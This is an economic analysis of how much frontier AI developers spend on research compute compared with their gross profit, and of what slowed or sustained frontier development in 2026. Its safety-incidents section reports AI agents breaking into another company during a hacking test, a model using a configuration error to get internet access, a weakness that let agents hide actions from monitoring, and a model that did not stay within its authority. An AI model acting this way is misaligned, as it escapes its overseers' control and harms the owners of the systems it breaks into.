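Anthropic spent at least 43% of its gross profit on R&D compute, well above the rule's maximum of 30%. Larger models also cost more to serve, and accounting for this at Anthropic's level of serving costs, about 15% of revenue, lowers the maximum to about 24%. After cloud companies' fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue and spent 55% of that on R&D compute.

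### OpenAI's compute and research spending

OpenAI is further from the rule. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on serving users. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports revenue of $3.7 billion and cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for 2024, based on documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Spending on R&D compute was therefore nearly five times gross profit.

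In 2025 OpenAI's gross profit rose to about $5.6 billion, but its R&D spending, including salaries, rose to $19.2 billion, or 3.4 times its gross profit. About $10.6 billion of that spending went to Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's compute, and this amount alone was nearly twice gross profit.

OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue in 2025. In Hao and Merrill's theory, a company whose serving costs exceed about 46% of revenue would earn more with a smaller model, regardless of how much it spent on training. OpenAI has since moved many of its users to smaller and cheaper models, but the theory doesn't cover the hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing.

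OpenAI doesn't expect its research spending to fall to near 30% of gross profit soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, almost $440 billion of it on training. OpenAI forecasts gross margins of 52% to 67%. If the remaining $225 billion is all cost of revenue, gross profit over the period would be about $240 billion to $460 billion, and training would cost about 96% to 180% of that.

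### Why developers spend more than the rule allows

One explanation for the gap is growth. A developer pays for research before it earns anything from the resulting model, so research spending should be compared with future gross profit. Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 would have been 30% of gross profit if gross profit had been 42% higher, and 24% if it had been 78% higher. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates how fast the company's costs are growing. If gross profit grows at the same rate, it will rise by 42% in three months and by 78% in five. A delay of three to five months between research and sales would then explain the whole gap. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined,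 though its costs also rose steeply.

Past spending provides a better check, because the later profits are known. Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2025 was 8.6 times its gross profit at the time, but only 9% of its gross profit a year later. By the rule, Anthropic should have spent more. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 90% of its gross profit in 2025, three times the rule's maximum. In hindsight, a year of growth explains Anthropic's spending but not OpenAI's.

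Anthropic also did not know in 2025 that its gross profit would grow a hundredfold. According to Hindustan Times, Dario Amodei said in early 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if he misjudged the growth rate by a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its compute commitments. Expected demand can therefore explain the budget only if the expectation was reasonable.

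Anthropic's handling of scarce chips shows how highly it values research. It manages its compute as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Customers wanted more than it could supply, and they paid about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving them. If one more dollar of serving would have brought in the same amount, Anthropic must expect a dollar of research compute to be worth at least that much later. The true figure is probably lower, because the customers it turned away may have been less profitable than those it served, and because cloud companies would have taken a share of the revenue. Anthropic could also have raised its prices instead of leaving customers waiting. Even so, a company that cared only about this year's profit would have used more of its chips to serve customers.

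The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Tunguz (2026), describes a different way of setting the budget. He says that a developer can spend $10 on serving capacity, earn $50 from it and put all of the profit into training. On this account the developer bases its training budget on the profit it has, rather than on what it expects the next model to earn. Gross profit then limits how much research the developer can do but isn't the reason for doing it, and a fall in sales would reduce research even if the next model's prospects were as good as ever. Anthropic's 43% is well short of all its gross profit, but it also has to pay its staff and sales partners.

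Some of the R&D compute may not be for training. The total includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's researchers also use a lot of compute this way. Their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of this use replaces work that engineers would otherwise have done, so it is more like spending on salaries than spending on training.

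Internal use also gives a developer a reason to train better models apart from serving customers. Suppose a model is worth half as much to its developer's own researchers as it earns in gross profit, and both values rise with quality in the same way. The maximum training budget then rises from 30% of gross profit to 45%, enough to cover Anthropic's 43%. Hao and Merrill say their theory leaves out the possibility that better models speed up later improvements. Anthropic considers that possibility very important. thezvi interprets its filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. In the amended filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo. These claims come from a company selling shares, but they are also risk warnings, which a company has less reason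 to exaggerate.

A theory that assumes developers maximise profit may be wrong for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its founders will keep just over half of the votes on most matters. They could choose to spend more on research than Anthropic's sales justify, or less if they thought the research was dangerous. The accounts alone can't show whether they have done either.

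### How rivals change the budget

Hao and Merrill's most unrealistic assumption is that the company has no competitors. As Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a monopolist that improves its product mostly replaces its own sales, so it gains only the extra amount customers will pay for the improvement. A developer with rivals may also have to improve its model to keep its customers.

Economists call the other side of this effect business stealing: a better product takes profits from competitors as well as creating new ones. It is fairly easy to add to the rule. Suppose that two developers divide customers in the ratio of their models' quality, raised to a power $k$. If $k$ is 2, a model that is 10% better attracts 21% more customers than its rival. A developer with a share $s$ of the market should then spend

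$$T = \alpha\left(|\gamma| + \frac{k(1-s)}{2}\right)G.$$

A monopolist has $s = 1$, which gives the original rule. A developer with a third of the market should spend 50% of its gross profit on training if $\gamma = -1$ and $k = 2$. Anthropic's 43% would require a $k$ of about 1.3, so fairly mild rivalry could explain it.

But competition also lowers prices, which reduces the gross profit available for research. In this example, three equal rivals together spend more than a monopolist if their combined gross profit is more than 60% of what the monopolist would have made. Below that level they spend less, even though each devotes a larger share of its profits to training. Rivalry therefore raises total spending when customers readily switch to a better model and developers can still charge well above the cost of serving them, but lowers it when customers treat the models as interchangeable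 and buy the cheapest.

Higher total spending doesn't necessarily produce a better frontier model, because rivals repeat one another's work. Suppose the three developers together earn as much gross profit as the monopolist would. Each earns a third of it and spends half of that on training, or 17% of the total, while the monopolist spends 30%. Each rival's model is then about 8% lower in quality than the monopolist's would have been, even though the three together spend 50% of the total. This comparison leaves out time, and the monopolist might take longer to build its better model.

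In patent-race models, several companies compete for one prize, and the more a company spends, the sooner it is likely to succeed. In Glenn Loury's version (1979), each company commits its money at the start. More competitors make each company spend less, but somebody usually wins sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead let companies pay as they go and stop once somebody has won, and in their model more competitors make each company spend more. Frontier developers commit to data centres years in advance, as in Loury's model, but they can redirect researchers and chips within weeks, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

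A simple contest shows roughly how much a race can add to spending. If three equal developers each have a chance of winning proportional to their spending, each will spend 22% of the prize, for a total of 67%. A single developer would be certain of the prize and would spend nothing to secure it. AI is a less extreme case because the runners-up still have customers, so the prize is only the difference between what the leader and its followers earn. The winner also usually has to defend it within months.

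*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models that last problem. Demand in the model depends on how a developer's AI compares with its rivals', so every advance by one company reduces the value of the others' models. Even the leader's model loses value quickly if the leader stops investing, and all the companies have to keep spending to hold their positions, which Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect. Their simulation reproduces the effect, but it has the same mechanisms as their equations, so it is not evidence that real customers behave this way. GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's flagship and the quick turnover of popular models on OpenRouter are better evidence, at least about programmers.

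### The inverted U and fast imitation

Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) proposed that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it. The effect depends on how close the competitors are. Suppose two developers with equally good models earn $2 billion a year each. If one pulls ahead, it earns $5 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Pulling ahead is therefore worth $3 billion a year, and catching up is worth $1 billion a year to a developer that has fallen behind.

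Now suppose fiercer price competition reduces the profits of level developers to $0.5 billion and those of a follower to $0.2 billion, while a leader still earns $5 billion. Pulling ahead is now worth $4.5 billion, so level developers try harder. Catching up is worth only $0.3 billion, so a follower has much less reason to try. More competition therefore speeds up the industry when competition is weak, because companies tend to stay level, but slows it down when competition is already intense, because one company soon gets ahead and the others try less hard to catch up.

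Aghion and colleagues tested this using data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. To check that competition was causing the difference, they used policy changes such as privatisation and the European single market, which affected some industries more than others. In 2013, however, Aamir Hashmi reported a mildly negative relationship in American data, rather than a peak in the middle. He suggested that the results might differ because American companies were less closely matched than British ones.

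OpenAI and Anthropic are closely matched, with their best models only two points apart on Epoch's index in September 2026. More competition between them would probably raise their spending, which could speed up their progress. But a price war could make catching up pointless for a developer well behind them, so fewer companies might try.

Imitation can either raise or lower the leader's incentive to invest, for similar reasons. If a follower can copy an advance cheaply, the leader soon has a close rival again and needs another advance to get ahead. But the leader also has less time to profit from each one. For a company that follows the rule, with $\gamma = -1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the best training budget is proportional to the length of its lead raised to the power $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.43. If imitators halve the time a model earns a profit, the best budget falls by 63%.

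Faster imitation reduces spending on new models when rivals match a model before its developer has recovered its cost, and when they sell their version for little more than it costs to run. It can raise spending when copying takes long enough for the leader to earn a good profit first, and when customers switch quickly to whoever is ahead. OpenAI moved ahead again with o3 after DeepSeek's R1 had undercut o1, but its investors were still covering its losses, so it could keep developing new models without having recovered the cost of the previous one.

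The same calculation applies if the lead lasts as long as before but half the customers leave for cheaper models. The best training budget again falls by 63%, but the quality of the best model falls by only 14%, because a large cut in training spending reduces quality only slightly. If Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress holds, better algorithms would make up that loss even on the smaller budget, and the frontier would be delayed by less than a year. On these assumptions, losing half the market would still hurt chip makers badly.

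## What slowed frontier development in 2026 and what kept it going

Many buyers switched to cheaper models in 2026, which allows a first run of the shock test, a check on whether frontier spending falls when buyers stop paying for the best model. Three other things could have slowed developers in the same months. Chips and electricity were scarce, investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off, and AI agents broke out of the environments their developers ran them in. If any of the four slowed development, spending, training or the number of releases should have fallen afterward.

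The table puts the main events in order. Most of the market events come from Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

| Month | Possible brake | What developers and their backers did |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Technology shares fell at least 10% from their peak | OpenAI raised $122 billion |
| April to June | Compute was short, and AI shares slumped in June | Anthropic raised $65 billion and rented a rival's data centre |
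| July | The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheap model, Kimi K3, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | OpenAI restarted its largest planned run |
| September | Heads of AI companies called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training again and shelved a model | OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra |
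| October | AI shares began a long fall | OpenAI resumed training |
| November | Voters backed limits on data centres, and shares fell further | OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic raised $107 billion |
| Early December | OpenAI's sales had stalled, and chip shares fell again | Anthropic's shares recovered |

### Thrifty buyers

Anthropic's sales growth slowed after the first half of the year. Its revenue rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion, but 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had first told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rise of about 45%. Revenue also grew by less in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Still, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple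 revenue in a year, slightly faster than the rate Josh You estimates for Anthropic's compute spending.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that customers were economizing. By Citi's figures, open models nearly doubled their share of OpenRouter's tokens between January and June, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second half of that period. But customers may take months to rebuild a product around a cheaper model, so sales could be affected later. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, though a yearly comparison can hide a few months of lower spending.

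The slowdown may have had causes other than satisfied buyers. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta and Microsoft, two large customers, were using more of their own AI tools. thezvi thinks Anthropic had a bad quarter for models because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some customers had concerns about how Fable retained their data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. On this account, customers who left wanted a better model, so the third quarter is evidence of demand for the frontier.

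Anthropic also cut back sales to customers who trained their own models on Claude's output, who accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue. If their share was 7% in the second quarter and fell to nothing in the third, the rest of Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 58%, compared with 47% for total revenue. That is still far below the rate in the spring, so the cutback explains at most a small part of the slowdown.

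OpenAI's sales stalled later and more completely. Its run rate had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and reached about $50 billion by the end of September. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so its debut can explain only the last two weeks of a two-month stall. A gap in releases is at least as plausible a cause, because sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September and OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

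OpenAI's more efficient models may also hold back its revenue. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The new model also uses fewer tokens, and OpenAI says it beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A customer who saved that much would have to give Astra more than three times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from them. Some customers won't need Astra, because GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of it on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

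Frontier spending nevertheless kept rising. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. One person who attended Anthropic's investor presentation said the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, about 50% higher than one research firm's estimate for October.

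Anthropic's commitments grew too. Press reports in mid-October put them at $518 billion or more, and the amended filing of 2 November put them at $895.4 billion. Part of the difference may come from a fuller count. If much of it comes from contracts Anthropic signed after its customers began to economise, that is good evidence that customers' thrift had not lowered Anthropic's expectations. So far, thrift has more clearly affected what developers sell than how much they spend. Developers have lowered prices and put more emphasis on the cost per task.

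### Scarce chips and power

A shortage can slow a developer without reducing its spending, because the developer pays more for whatever it can get. Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, and its accounts are consistent with this. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though sales grew. Rijo links the loss to $5 billion of compute that Anthropic bought on short-term contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $1.82 in the first half to $1.70 in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

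Anthropic even rented compute from a competitor, SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 until May 2029, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting by Your AI Reference (2026). That is $15 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025. At the full rate, three months' rent would equal more than a third of Anthropic's compute costs for the third quarter.

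In this case, customer spending shifted chips from one frontier developer to another. SpaceX could have used the cluster for its own training but evidently valued the rent more, and Anthropic could afford the rent because its models sold better. The deal may not have reduced frontier training overall, since Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, but it did concentrate that training in the company with more customers. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so this is one of the few large commitments that could be cut quickly if Anthropic's sales fell.

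Investing News Network reports that a shortage of power made data centres slower and more expensive to build. A suitable site needs land, permits and a large grid connection, which is one reason Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack used several developers at once. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that midterm voters backed limits on data centres in November. Limits on new sites would affect capacity in later years, because the data centres that opened in 2026 already had their permits.

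Limited chip supply may slow frontier development more than the events of 2026 suggest. On Epoch AI's figures, the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, while the world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. To stay on trend, the largest training runs would therefore have to nearly double their share of that capacity every year. If the largest run used 1% of world capacity today, its successor would need all of it in about seven years. Developers would have to slow down before then even if customers, investors and regulators all wanted them to continue.

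### Investors' doubts

AI shares fell several times in 2026, and the longest fall began soon after the Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. On 30 October the Nasdaq lost more than 3.5%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). By 25 November an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, and Alphabet was about 35% below its midyear level, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

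Falling share prices are an imperfect measure of doubts about AI because investors were also reacting to higher inflation, proposed tariffs and the elections. Long-term US Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2002, which raises the cost of any large construction project. According to Investing News Network, investors were less worried about demand for AI than about whether companies could afford to borrow and build enough to meet it.

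The largest spenders kept investing. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, *Fortune* reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. With their third-quarter results in late October, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips even as their investors grew more sceptical, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026). These companies make large profits from other businesses, so they can ignore a falling share price for longer than a start-up can.

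Anthropic sold its shares in the middle of the fall. On 18 November it priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and sold about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, compared with the $2 trillion investors had been discussing in early October.

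The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, fell to $73.85 within a week, and on 3 December stood 45% above the offer price. These swings did not directly affect Anthropic's budget, because it already had the money. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its $79.4 billion share of the offering plus the proceeds of the private sale bring the total to about $237 billion, before any spending since then. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion in commitments due within 12 months, but only about a quarter of all its commitments. Anthropic can get through a bad year in the markets on its savings, but it needs much higher sales or new borrowing to pay for its plans.

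Some of the new money came from companies that profit when Anthropic spends it. The private buyers included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which design or make chips, and Alphabet, which rents out its own chips. Their investment may reflect confidence in Anthropic, but they could also recover part of the money as revenue.

OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, but it is more exposed than Anthropic because it loses far more money and has about $750 billion of compute commitments to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, those commitments would come to nearly four times its current run rate each year. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, but Hindustan Times reports that it had to reduce both the size of the round and the valuation it sought. Shares in Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell by around 8% on 4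 December, after the report of OpenAI's stalled sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*.

### Borrowing against a developer's promises

Developers also rely on lenders, whose terms changed more than those of Anthropic's shareholders. In a case study of 12 August, Epoch AI examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run rate was less than $9 billion. Lenders provided much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales surged, so they were relying on expected demand.

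The largest part is a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan, which is secured by the chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Broadcom's promise accounts for most of the difference, but the protected lenders also get their money back first. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google covering part of the risk.

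Before the autumn, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. In the autumn, investors began to doubt the guarantors as well as the borrowers. By 25 November Broadcom's shares were 41% below their 2026 high. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default was at a record. Both companies remain far stronger than the borrowers they support. Investors were much more worried about CoreWeave, which borrows to build data centres and rents them to AI developers. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%.

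Expensive borrowing is less of an obstacle for chips than it sounds. If a borrower repays a loan $L$ in equal yearly instalments over $n$ years at an interest rate $r$, each payment is

$$\frac{rL}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

A $10 billion loan for chips, repaid over five years, requires payments of $2.36 billion a year at 5.75% interest and $3.20 billion at 18%. More than tripling the rate raises the payments by only 36%, because most of the money repays principal. A data centre lasts longer, so its loan can run longer and interest makes up more of the payments. On a 20-year loan, raising the rate to 18% from 7.75%, the rate one of Anthropic's projects pays, would increase the payments by 87%. High rates would therefore slow data centre construction well before they made chips unaffordable. Lenders could stop both construction and chip purchases by refusing to lend.

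By early December, investors' doubts had reduced the amount OpenAI could raise and made borrowing much more expensive for weaker data centre companies, but had not visibly reduced training at either leading developer. Developers contract for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so if data centres fail to find lenders in late 2026, the supply of compute for training would fall mainly in 2028.

### Safety incidents

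Of the four factors that slowed development, only safety incidents directly stopped training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on models intended for products for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After its own incidents, Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

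Releases continued, with restrictions. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

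Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

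The two OpenAI pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a complete halt of that length would reduce progress by about one point, too little for outsiders to detect with any confidence. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the first pause covered only some of the training and researchers could work on other things.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra than the original plan implied. Safety concerns slowed frontier development at OpenAI by only weeks, and both of its training pauses had ended by October.

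Safety work could have a more lasting effect by taking up researchers' time, and a shift of researchers from capability to safety would not appear as a pause. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company would need to direct even more of its talent towards checking that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

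### Reasons to continue without more customers

Even if outside buyers became satisfied with existing models, developers might still want better ones for their own research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

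Those two findings are compatible. If Claude did a share $a$ of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.26$, research would be 1.35 times as fast, and Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. Even these estimates are optimistic, because experiments still have to wait for chips. But the same formula gives a tenfold speed-up if Claude does 90% of the work, so automating the last parts of the work would increase the pace much more than automating the first. A developer that expects to reach that level of automation has a strong reason to keep improving its models.

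Internal users may not always want the best model, though. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol, the cheaper of its two new models, by default. Research use also gives companies a reason to spend money but brings in no revenue. If customers stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have to fund this work from savings or persuade investors that it would pay off later.

Contracts would also keep developers supplied with compute for a while. If customers used Claude half as much, Anthropic would still have to pay for its chips. Serving took about $2.4 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, so halving it would free $1.2 billion for research, an increase of about 20%. The drop in use could therefore speed up research at first, but the lost revenue would make the next round of contracts harder to afford. Anthropic could instead rent out the spare chips, as SpaceX did, because a contract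 obliges a developer to pay for compute but not to train a frontier model with it.

Governments, which funded AI before it had customers, are another possible source of money. Rivalry with China could persuade them to pay again, but they would need to spend far more. Over the next 12 months, Anthropic alone owes payments worth nearly three times NASA's annual budget. Governments can also slow frontier development, and investors expected the Democratic gains in November to bring tighter regulation and make data centre expansion slower and more expensive.

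A developer might also spend heavily because it believes the first company to automate AI research will gain a decisive lead. Anthropic's filing suggests that the company holds a version of this belief. A developer that believes this has little reason to stop when its current customers are satisfied. But investors have to share the belief, and OpenAI's experience suggests that many also want sales. OpenAI's investors grew more worried about its finances as its sales disappointed, although the wider fall in AI shares probably contributed.

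### What a pause costs

A training pause costs a developer little at first, because it can keep selling its existing models. The larger cost comes later, if its next model is late and customers move to a rival. OpenAI's shortfall at the end of November gives a rough upper limit on this cost. Its internal outlook must have been about $62 billion, so the shortfall was about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI that much only if it caused the whole shortfall. Price cuts and competition probably caused much of it, so the true cost may have been far lower.

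Anthropic's filing links its success to having the most advanced models, which gives it a similar reason not to fall behind. thezvi concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators voluntarily but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' majority of the votes makes that promise easier to keep, because other shareholders can't overrule them. The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

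OpenAI's delay in going public is weaker evidence that safety concerns could override commercial ones than the decisions to stop training and to shelve a finished model. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told *Fortune* that the company had a lot to do on safety and called this an "ill-advised moment" for a listing. But Friar had told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She had left open an earlier date only if business kept improving. OpenAI therefore gave up little that it had been counting on, and postponing a share sale doesn't slow research.

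Each developer would lose much less by pausing if all of them paused, because no customers would leave for a rival that kept going. Investors seemed to agree in September, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell by more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, whereas the other three could save money if the competition eased. Chip shares recovered within about a week, partly because Meta's new AI assistant had become a hit.
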